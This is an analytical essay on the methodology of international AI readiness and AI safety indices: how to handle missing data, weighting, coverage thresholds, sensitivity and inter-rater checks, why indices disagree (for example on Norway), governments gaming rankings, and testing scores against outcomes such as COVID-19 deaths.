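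The Diversity pillar in Stanford's index is a real example. Its only indicator compares how common AI skills are among women and men on LinkedIn, and 11 of the 36 countries had no data for it. Under the median rule, those 11 countries' scores for the entire pillar were estimates. This did little harm because the pillar's weight is only 1 out of 35.

Some compilers avoid the choice by averaging whatever values a country has. In *Step 3 (Part II): Missing data*, a training course from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Domínguez-Torreiro (2019) calls this "shadow imputation" because it gives the same result as filling each blank with the country's own average. In the example, a country that averages 70 on the other pillars would get 70 for testing, and one that averages 30 would get 30. Even if neither country has a developer, their testing scores would differ by 40 points, entirely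 because of things like universities and broadband.

Domínguez-Torreiro also warns that shadow imputation and mean imputation both encourage countries not to report poor results. Imputing the median does too, and rescaling makes the problem worse. Suppose the country that scored 0 had withheld its results. Its missing score would be filled in with the median of the five known values, which is 60. The lowest known value would be 40, so rescaling would turn 40 into 0 and 60 into 33. The country that withheld its results would rise from 0 to 33, while the country that reported 40 would fall to 0.

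The best argument for scoring missing data as zero is that a country gains nothing by withholding information. Zeros suit an indicator such as "has published its test results", because a country whose developers have published nothing should score zero on it. For an indicator of whether developers test their AI systems, zeros are unfair to developers that test without publishing the results, and meaningless for countries without a developer.

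### Why the blanks are not random

Filling gaps with a typical value is reasonable if the gaps are accidental, for instance because a statistical office lost some files. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) distinguishes between gaps that are unrelated to any of the data, gaps that other recorded data explain, and gaps that depend on the missing value itself. Its example of the last kind is income surveys, where high-income households are less likely to answer. The average reported income would then be too low.

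Blanks on AI testing are mostly not accidental. One of the two main causes is that most countries have no frontier developer. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that model production remains concentrated in the United States and China. The OECD handbook would probably class these gaps as explained by other facts, like the blanks left when a survey tells people to skip a question because of an earlier answer. Statisticians usually consider such gaps fairly harmless because they can estimate the missing value from similar cases. Here, though, the correct entry is "not applicable", because a country such as Peru has no test result to estimate.

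The other cause of missing data is secrecy. Stanford HAI says that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. If developers with poor test results are more likely to withhold them, the known scores are too high on average, and filling gaps with the median overrates the developers that didn't publish. The bias could also run the other way, since a careful developer may withhold detailed results for security reasons. Overrating seems more likely overall, because a company with good results can publish a summary without revealing anything dangerous.

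The OECD handbook says that no statistical test can establish whether data are missing because of the values themselves. When compilers have reason to suspect that they are, they should explicitly model the pattern of missing data. The handbook adds that this can be very difficult and may require ad hoc assumptions that affect the whole result.

The model for the testing indicator could be simple. Suppose that 27 of the 30 unmeasured countries have no developer and three have developers that disclose nothing. The compiler marks the 27 as "not applicable" and assumes a score for the other three, for example 35, which is 20 points below the median. The compiler also publishes the results for scores of 0 and 55. The assumption is still a guess, but it now affects three countries instead of 30, and readers can see how much it changes the results.

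More sophisticated statistics would not help much with so little data. One method fills gaps with values from the most similar countries, often the closest three. But most of the countries closest to Peru in income and population have no frontier developer either, so the values would have to come from three of the six countries that do. Another method predicts missing values from other indicators. Domínguez-Torreiro suggests that this requires correlations of around 0.6, and nobody knows whether testing correlates that strongly with anything in a typical AI index.

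Multiple imputation is more informative because it fills each blank several times with different plausible values, which shows the compiler how much the results vary. The OECD handbook notes that a single estimate understates the uncertainty. In the example, the testing scores of the six measured countries have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 31. Filling in the median for the other 30 countries lowers it to 13, so the data looks more settled only because most of it is imputed.

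Domínguez-Torreiro is less concerned when data isn't missing at random, and says that good imputation methods often still work fairly well. That may be true of a dataset with a few gaps. But his rule of thumb is that imputation is often unreliable when more than 40% of a dataset's values are missing, and the testing indicator is missing 83%.

### Leaving the indicator out

Domínguez-Torreiro recommends dropping an indicator if fewer than half of the countries have data for it. Stanford's team did something similar by giving a weight of zero to three indicators that covered 33%, 36% and 39% of countries in 2023. A testing indicator that covered 17% would presumably also have been given a weight of zero.

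Dropping the indicator lets the compiler avoid inventing values. However, countries whose developers test thoroughly get no credit for it, and readers may not notice that the index leaves out testing. The OECD handbook advises compilers to start from what they ideally want to measure, not from the indicators available. A compiler who drops testing can still follow this advice by keeping a "Testing" row in the published framework, marked "insufficient data", with the coverage beside it. The row would also show governments and companies what they could disclose.

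Stanford's 2025 edition reportedly left out indicators on a larger scale, going from 42 scored indicators to 23. Those figures come from AI Spectrum India; the announcement by Fattorini and colleagues mentions only a "streamlined indicator set". In June 2026, the web page for Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* still described 42 indicators in eight pillars, with rankings that ended in 2023, so it had probably not been updated for the new edition. AI Spectrum India wrongly says the data runs through 2025 (the announcement says 2024), but its figure of 23 is specific and fits the announcement, so the cut very likely happened.

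The reduction is a little smaller than it sounds, because only 39 of the 42 indicators counted toward the default ranking in the 2024 edition. The other three already had a weight of zero.

The Responsible AI pillar remained after the cut, but it isn't clear which of its six conference counts did. None of them can have been dropped for missing data, because all six covered every country. The team may have combined them into one total, as Stanford HAI does in its 2026 report. The cut didn't remove any measure of testing, safeguards or incident reporting, because the 2024 edition had none.

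The cut may have changed some rankings considerably. Fattorini and colleagues ranked India fourth for 2023, with 25.54 points. AI Spectrum India reports that the country climbed from seventh to third, with 21.59 points. The most likely explanation for the different starting rank is that the team recalculated earlier years with the new indicators. If so, the choice of indicators alone lowered India's 2023 rank by three places.

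### Lowering the weight or using a proxy

A low weight keeps the indicator in the index and limits the damage from bad estimates. In the example, where the pillar has 2 of 40 weight points, filling a missing score with the median instead of zero changes a country's total by 2.75 points. If the compiler raised the pillar's weight to 8 and kept the other weights the same, the same choice would change the total by 9.6 points.

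The drawback of weighting indicators by data quality is that the weights no longer show how much each subject matters. The OECD handbook warns that this method favours information that is easy to get and penalises whatever is hard to measure. AI safety practice is hard to measure almost everywhere, so it would get a low weight, which readers could easily mistake for a judgement about its importance.

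One solution is to publish two weights, one for an indicator's importance and one adjusted for data coverage. The compiler could give testing an importance weight of 8, multiply it by the 17% coverage, and use the result, about 1.3, in the calculation. Readers would see that the compiler considers testing important and that the data is poor, and the adjusted weight would rise automatically as more countries disclosed results. Countries where testing doesn't apply would have to be left out of the coverage figure, or the adjusted weight could never approach 8. Stanford's tool lets users change the weights with sliders, but they can't change how it fills in missing values. Fattorini and colleagues suggest adding a feature for comparing methods.

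A proxy can fill more cells, but it changes what the indicator measures. The OECD handbook gives the example of counting employees who have access to a computer when nobody knows how many use one. It recommends checking a proxy against the real measure where both exist. For the testing indicator, the compiler could make this check in only six countries. With six data points, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so the check would miss many useful proxies. A proxy that passed might still fail elsewhere, because the six countries have frontier developers and most of the others don't.

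A proxy is most useful for developers that don't disclose their safety practices. For example, a compiler who can't find a company's test results could record whether an outside institute has confirmed testing the model. A country with no developers has no testing practices for a proxy to represent.

### Restricting the index to countries with data

Most large indices exclude countries with too many gaps, but their thresholds differ. Domínguez-Torreiro suggests requiring data on at least 65–75% of the indicators, and applying the rule to each pillar as well as the whole index. Otherwise a country with full economic data and an empty safety pillar would pass. Stanford's team requires an average of 70% over three years, across all pillars together. It kept six countries that missed the threshold, including Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, because of their strategic importance, but advises readers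 to interpret these countries' results with caution.

The IMF has a much lower threshold. In December 2024, it revised its AI Preparedness Index to remove any sub-index score based on less than 25% of the variables, along with the country's total score. This affected nine economies. Seven of them lost their score for innovation and economic integration, which has six variables, so they had data for one at most. A country with data for two of the six still gets a score.

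There was too little data on Taiwan's digital infrastructure to give it a total score, probably because much of that data comes from the United Nations, of which Taiwan isn't a member. According to Stanford HAI, a single Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip, so scoring Taiwan's digital infrastructure as zero would have been absurd, and using the median not much better. Reporting "not available" is uninformative but accurate.

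A safety index limited to countries with frontier developers would cover four countries if it used the Future of Life Institute's latest company grades: the United States, the United Kingdom, China and France. The comparison would be fair in that the questions apply to all four, but it would be little more than a ranking of nine companies grouped by country. France would come last because of Mistral, even though it is one of the few countries with a frontier developer. The other countries would learn nothing about their own governments' practices.

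It would be better to publish two tables, one covering government practice in as many countries as possible and the other covering company practice in the few countries where the question applies. The compiler shouldn't add the two scores together, because a total that includes company testing isn't comparable with one that doesn't.

### Publishing the figures without a ranking

A compiler can also publish the data without a ranking and let readers compare countries themselves. Fattorini and colleagues describe the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, an online collection of national AI policies and data, as having rich data but no index or ranking. Missing values do no harm in such a collection because no score is calculated from them. Publishing only the data is probably the best option for a new safety indicator in its first year or two, when the compiler doesn't yet know how many countries will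 have data or how reliable it will be.

Fewer people will pay attention if the indicators are published without an overall ranking. A minister who would ignore a table of 40 safety indicators may well react to being ranked 35th in the world. Journalists can also build their own ranking from the published figures, and they may treat every missing value as a zero without saying so.

If the compiler publishes a ranking, each total should appear next to the country's coverage, meaning the share of indicators that have data. Stanford puts coverage in an appendix, which lists 55% for Russia and 98% for Germany in 2023. Stanford's team presumably filled most of Russia's gaps with medians, so a large part of Russia's total describes a typical country rather than Russia.

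## Checking whether the scores can be trusted

Printing coverage beside each total shows that a score may be unreliable, but not how far a country's rank could move. Compilers can check the scores by recalculating the index with other weights and estimates, having a second person score the same evidence, comparing the ranking with other indices, and comparing it with later outcomes. Recalculating the index takes little more than a spreadsheet. The comparison with outcomes can take years, but it is the only check that can show whether a score predicts anything.

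### Changing the weights and estimates

For the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, auditors recalculated the ranking in 47 ways. They combined seven methods of rescaling the indicators with three sets of weights and two kinds of average, and added five methods that use only the order of the countries. In the linear versions, which stay closest to the published method, about 65% of countries moved by ten places or fewer. The top and bottom of the ranking were the most stable.

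| Country | Published rank | Published range |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6–11 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

China's range extends only slightly above its rank but 30 places below it, probably because some versions weight the three pillars equally, which raises civil society engagement from 10% of the total to a third.

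These ranges are probably too narrow. They use only 15 of the 47 versions, drop each country's best and worst results, and leave out the geometric average, which moved ranks the most. An ordinary average lets a high score make up for a low one, so a country scoring 90 and 10 gets the same result as one scoring 50 and 50. A geometric average multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, which gives the first country 30 and the second 50. The index's team understandably wanted ranges that matched its own method, but a safety index should include this harsher average, because good cybersecurity doesn't make up for a developer that never tests its models.

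Removing the imputed values changed most countries' ranks very little, since only 3.6% of the data from outside sources was missing. But both Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda moved by ten places or more. Imputing an indicator with 83% of its values missing, like the testing example above, could distort the ranks much more.

Zeng's team reports no such check for the *Global Index for AI Safety*, but the published totals allow a rough one. If Norway's score of 22.8 is off by up to two points in either direction, its rank could be anywhere from 25th to 33rd. The weight sliders in the tool by Fattorini and colleagues can't replace this check, because they show readers one ranking at a time instead of a range.

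### Having two people score the same evidence

Recalculating an index assumes that its entries are right. To test the entries, two people have to score the same documents without seeing each other's answers. Ordinary review is a weaker test, because a reviewer who starts from a finished questionnaire may accept a doubtful answer. The Global Index on Responsible AI has three rounds of review after the country researcher finishes, but its methodology doesn't report how often independent scorers agree.

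A plain percentage of agreement can look better than it is. Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the scorers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people decide whether each of 50 countries has an AI safety institute, and each says yes for ten. Both say yes for seven countries and no for 37, and they disagree on six, so they agree on 44 of the 50, or 88%. If each had picked ten countries at random, they would agree on about 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so kappa is only about 0.63.

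The disputed cases are more useful than the number. Argentina's police unit would probably have been one, and disagreement over it might have led Zeng's team to define "safety institution" more tightly before publishing.

A dispute over whether a document is a guideline or a draft can change a country's rank. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, a guideline earns 7 points and a draft earns 1, out of a possible 22 for each policy topic. For a topic in the Trust and Safety dimension, that difference changes a country's total by about 0.8 points, which is the gap between Egypt in 48th place and Jordan in 49th. The index gives Jordan a range of 45th to 50th, but the Jordan News headline, *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index*, gives a single global rank.

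### Why Norway is both first and 28th

Norway ranks first of 135 countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI and 28th of 40 in the Beijing index. Because the lists differ in length, a fair comparison uses only the 35 countries in both, among which Norway ranks first and 26th. The rank correlation between the two indices is 0.02, so their orders are practically unrelated.

Most of this disagreement comes from how the indices rank Europe. Eleven of the 35 countries belong to the EU or, like Norway, to the wider European Economic Area. Their median rank is sixth in the Global Index on Responsible AI and 26th in the Beijing index. Within this group, though, the two rankings correlate at 0.58, compared with 0.27 among the other 24 countries. The samples are small, but this suggests that the indices differ more on how Europe as a whole compares with other countries than on how European countries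 compare with each other.

The most likely cause is EU law. The Global Index counts the EU's AI Act as equivalent to a national framework, and it gives the most points for binding laws. The Beijing index's list of laws doesn't include the Act for any member state. Norway isn't in the EU, but it adopts much of the EU's market law, so it may have benefited from the same rule.

The indices also measure different things. In the Global Index, the policy indicator called Safety and Security makes up 3% of the total, the same weight as the share of electricity from low-carbon sources. Because of its hydropower, Norway gets about as many points for its electricity as any country can get for its AI safety policy. The Beijing index gives much more weight to safety institutions and lists none for Norway.

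Dates explain little of the difference between Norway's results in the two indices. The Global Index covers 23 months of evidence, and the Beijing index came out about 15 months into that period. For dates to explain the difference, Norway would have had to do most of its work in the last eight months. Dates may matter more for the United States, which fell from fifth in the first edition of the Global Index to 27th in the second, after President Biden's executive order on AI safety had been repealed. But the method also changed, and the Global Index advises against comparing total scores between editions.

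Scores in the Beijing ranking are close together, which exaggerates the gap. Assuming the six pillars have equal weight, a safety institution that earned half marks would add about 8 points to Norway's score and raise it from 28th to 13th. Overall, most of the disagreement comes from differences in concepts, including the decision about EU law, and would remain even with better data.

### How far AI indices agree

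Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, made a similar comparison of seven indices, correlating the published scores for each pair. The first five were Stanford's tool, the Oxford Insights and IMF indices, Tortoise Media's Global AI Index and the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit, and their ten correlations averaged 47%. Adding the AGILE Index and the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI makes 21 pairs and lowers the average to 33%, so the 11 new pairs must average about 20%.

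The correlation between indices varies widely by pair. It is 0.93 for Oxford Insights and the IMF, 0.05 for Tortoise and the OECD, and −0.44 for Stanford and the Global Index.

The averages probably overstate the disagreement. The OECD toolkit covers digital policy in general, the scores date from 2023 to 2025, and each pair of indices has a different set of countries in common. Stanford's 36 countries are mostly rich or large, and correlations tend to be lower when the countries are alike. Levy Yeyati acknowledges several of these problems. Comparing raw ranks is even less reliable. India's ranks differ by 61 places because it is fourth among Stanford's 36 countries and 65th on the IMF's much longer list.

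Scores often correlate more strongly when they cover a narrower subject. The first Global Index's score for government frameworks correlates at 0.76 with Oxford Insights' score for governance and ethics and at 0.73 with the IMF's score for regulation and ethics, but at only 0.27 with AGILE's score for governance instruments. Indicators with nearly the same name can still rank countries differently, so a compiler should compare pillars and indicators as well as totals.

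Levy Yeyati offers five explanations for the disagreement:

1. Compilers define AI readiness differently.
2. They measure what is easy to count.
3. Their data lags behind the technology.
4. They apply the same yardstick to rich and poor countries.
5. They build in political assumptions, which governments then follow.

The first two fit the Norwegian case well. The fifth is partly a result of rankings rather than a reason they disagree, but it matters a lot for a safety index.

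### When countries aim for the score

Levy Yeyati argues that governments "invest for the index", doing what raises their rank instead of what their citizens need. Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI, for example, includes the goal of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. Several Latin American governments have published AI strategies, often in English, with almost no money to carry them out, though Levy Yeyati calls this evidence anecdotal.

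These examples show that governments care about their ranks, but not that rankings made them spend badly. A better test would be whether budgets shift after an index adds or drops an indicator.

Places can use a high rank to promote themselves. I amsterdam, a website that helps international companies settle in Amsterdam, advertised the Dutch result in *Netherlands ranks #1 in the new Global Index on Responsible AI*.

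Safety scores could be easy to raise. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, issuing a guideline is worth 7 points on a topic, while including a budget in a strategy is worth a quarter of a point. Government programmes are worth 2 points each, regardless of size, for up to three programmes. A government could also satisfy a yes-or-no indicator by renaming an existing office "AI safety institute".

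Compilers can make the scores harder to game by giving most of the credit for things that take effort to fake, such as completed tests and published investigations. They could also let credit for a document expire if nobody finds evidence within two years that it has been implemented.

### When agreement comes from shared sources

In 2023, the British think tank Chatham House observed that many states had made it policy to rise in AI rankings. It also criticised the data, because some indicators relied on what LinkedIn users wrote about their own skills, and one came from a voluntary survey of executives for which McKinsey didn't release the raw data. According to Chatham House, Oxford Insights took seven of its ten indicators from other indices at the time. Oxford Insights now has 69 indicators, but index compilers still borrow from each other.

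In the weights below, we assume that the pillars of the Beijing index count equally. The entries for the Oxford Insights index come from *Data Critique*, a university project page about its 2024 edition.

| Source | Global Index for AI Safety | Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | Oxford Insights 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Cybersecurity Index, from the International Telecommunication Union | About 8% of the total | 1.2% of the total | Part of the Government pillar |
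| GovTech data on digital government, from the World Bank | Not used | 2% of the total | Part of the Government pillar |

Oxford Insights' 2024 edition also used the Global Index on Responsible AI as a source. An error in one index can therefore carry over into another, which will then seem to confirm it.

The Global AI Dataset project could make double counting more common. Its second version combines 11 sources into almost 26,000 measures for 227 countries and territories, which could save compilers weeks of work. Early plans include country indices of AI safety, one of which would compare a country's computing power with its safety laws. The dataset holds both the Global Index on Responsible AI and the World Bank's GovTech data. Once it includes the 2026 edition, an index that used both would count some of the same facts about digital government twice. Anyone who builds an index from the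 dataset should trace each measure to whoever first collected it.

The more weight two indices give to a shared source, the more it inflates their agreement. If each index takes half its score from the same source, and the other halves are unrelated but equally spread out, the indices will correlate at 0.5 without any independent agreement. A shared source that counts for 1% makes almost no difference. Before treating the 0.93 correlation between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices as confirmation of either, a compiler should remove the indicators they share and recalculate it.

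Shared authors cause a similar problem. China is third in the Beijing index and first in the AGILE Index 2025, and China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) describes another AI governance index that ranks it second. Zeng's team built the first two indices with related methods, so the three rankings are not three independent confirmations that China governs AI well.

### Testing a preparedness score against a pandemic

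Indices built from separate sources can agree and still fail to predict anything. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, just before COVID-19 began to spread, scored countries on how well prepared they were for a pandemic.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a correlation of 0.82 between these two measures of preparedness. Their correlations with reported COVID-19 deaths per million, using data up to July 2020 at the latest, were only 0.31 and 0.37. These weak correlations were also in the wrong direction, since countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths.

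Later studies were more favourable to the index. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) studied the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55). *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the early link between higher scores and more deaths to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks in highly developed countries.

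Well-prepared countries had looked worse partly because they recorded more of their COVID-19 cases. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found no relation between the index and reported cases after adjusting for national income. When it used estimated infections instead, each 10% increase in the score was associated with a 13.5% lower infection rate 100 days after a country's first reported case.

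This doesn't fully vindicate the index. Researchers made these adjustments after the raw figures turned out badly, and Goldschmidt's result covers few countries and depends on the date. Still, the first studies treated reported deaths too readily as a fair measure of performance.

This problem is worse for AI safety, because incident records are much less complete than death records. Compilers should therefore choose a narrower outcome to check the scores against, before they see the results. When a widely used chatbot fails in many countries at once, as Grok did when it produced sexualised images, they could record how many days each regulator took to act. If countries with high scores for incident reporting respond no faster than the rest, the score probably isn't measuring much. A fast response can still be a bad one, so this would test only part of the index.

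### What to print beside each score

An honest publication shows four things next to a country's score: its coverage, the date of the evidence, the share of the score that rests on imputed values, and a range of ranks. The Global Index on Responsible AI has published enough to work these out for some countries:

| | Hong Kong | Palestine |
|---|---|---|
| Published rank | 43 | 98 |
| Range of ranks | 41–49 | 97–108 |
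| Indicators with data | 33 of 38 | 30 of 38 |
| Share of score imputed, roughly | 10% | 16% |
| Survey evidence | November 2023 to September 2025 | November 2023 to September 2025 |

The imputed share is smaller than the number of gaps suggests, because all the missing indicators belong to a pillar worth 30% of the total. In an index with a heavily weighted safety pillar, the imputed share could be larger than the number of gaps suggests. The date should cover both the oldest and the newest evidence, because one recent law can make a set of old records look current.

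The range needs a note on how the compilers calculated it. If it often spans ten places or more, they would do better to publish broad groups of countries than exact ranks. Norway stays in first place across its whole range, but that range reflects only changes to the formula. Three scoring disputes the size of Jordan's would erase Norway's lead of about two points over Italy.
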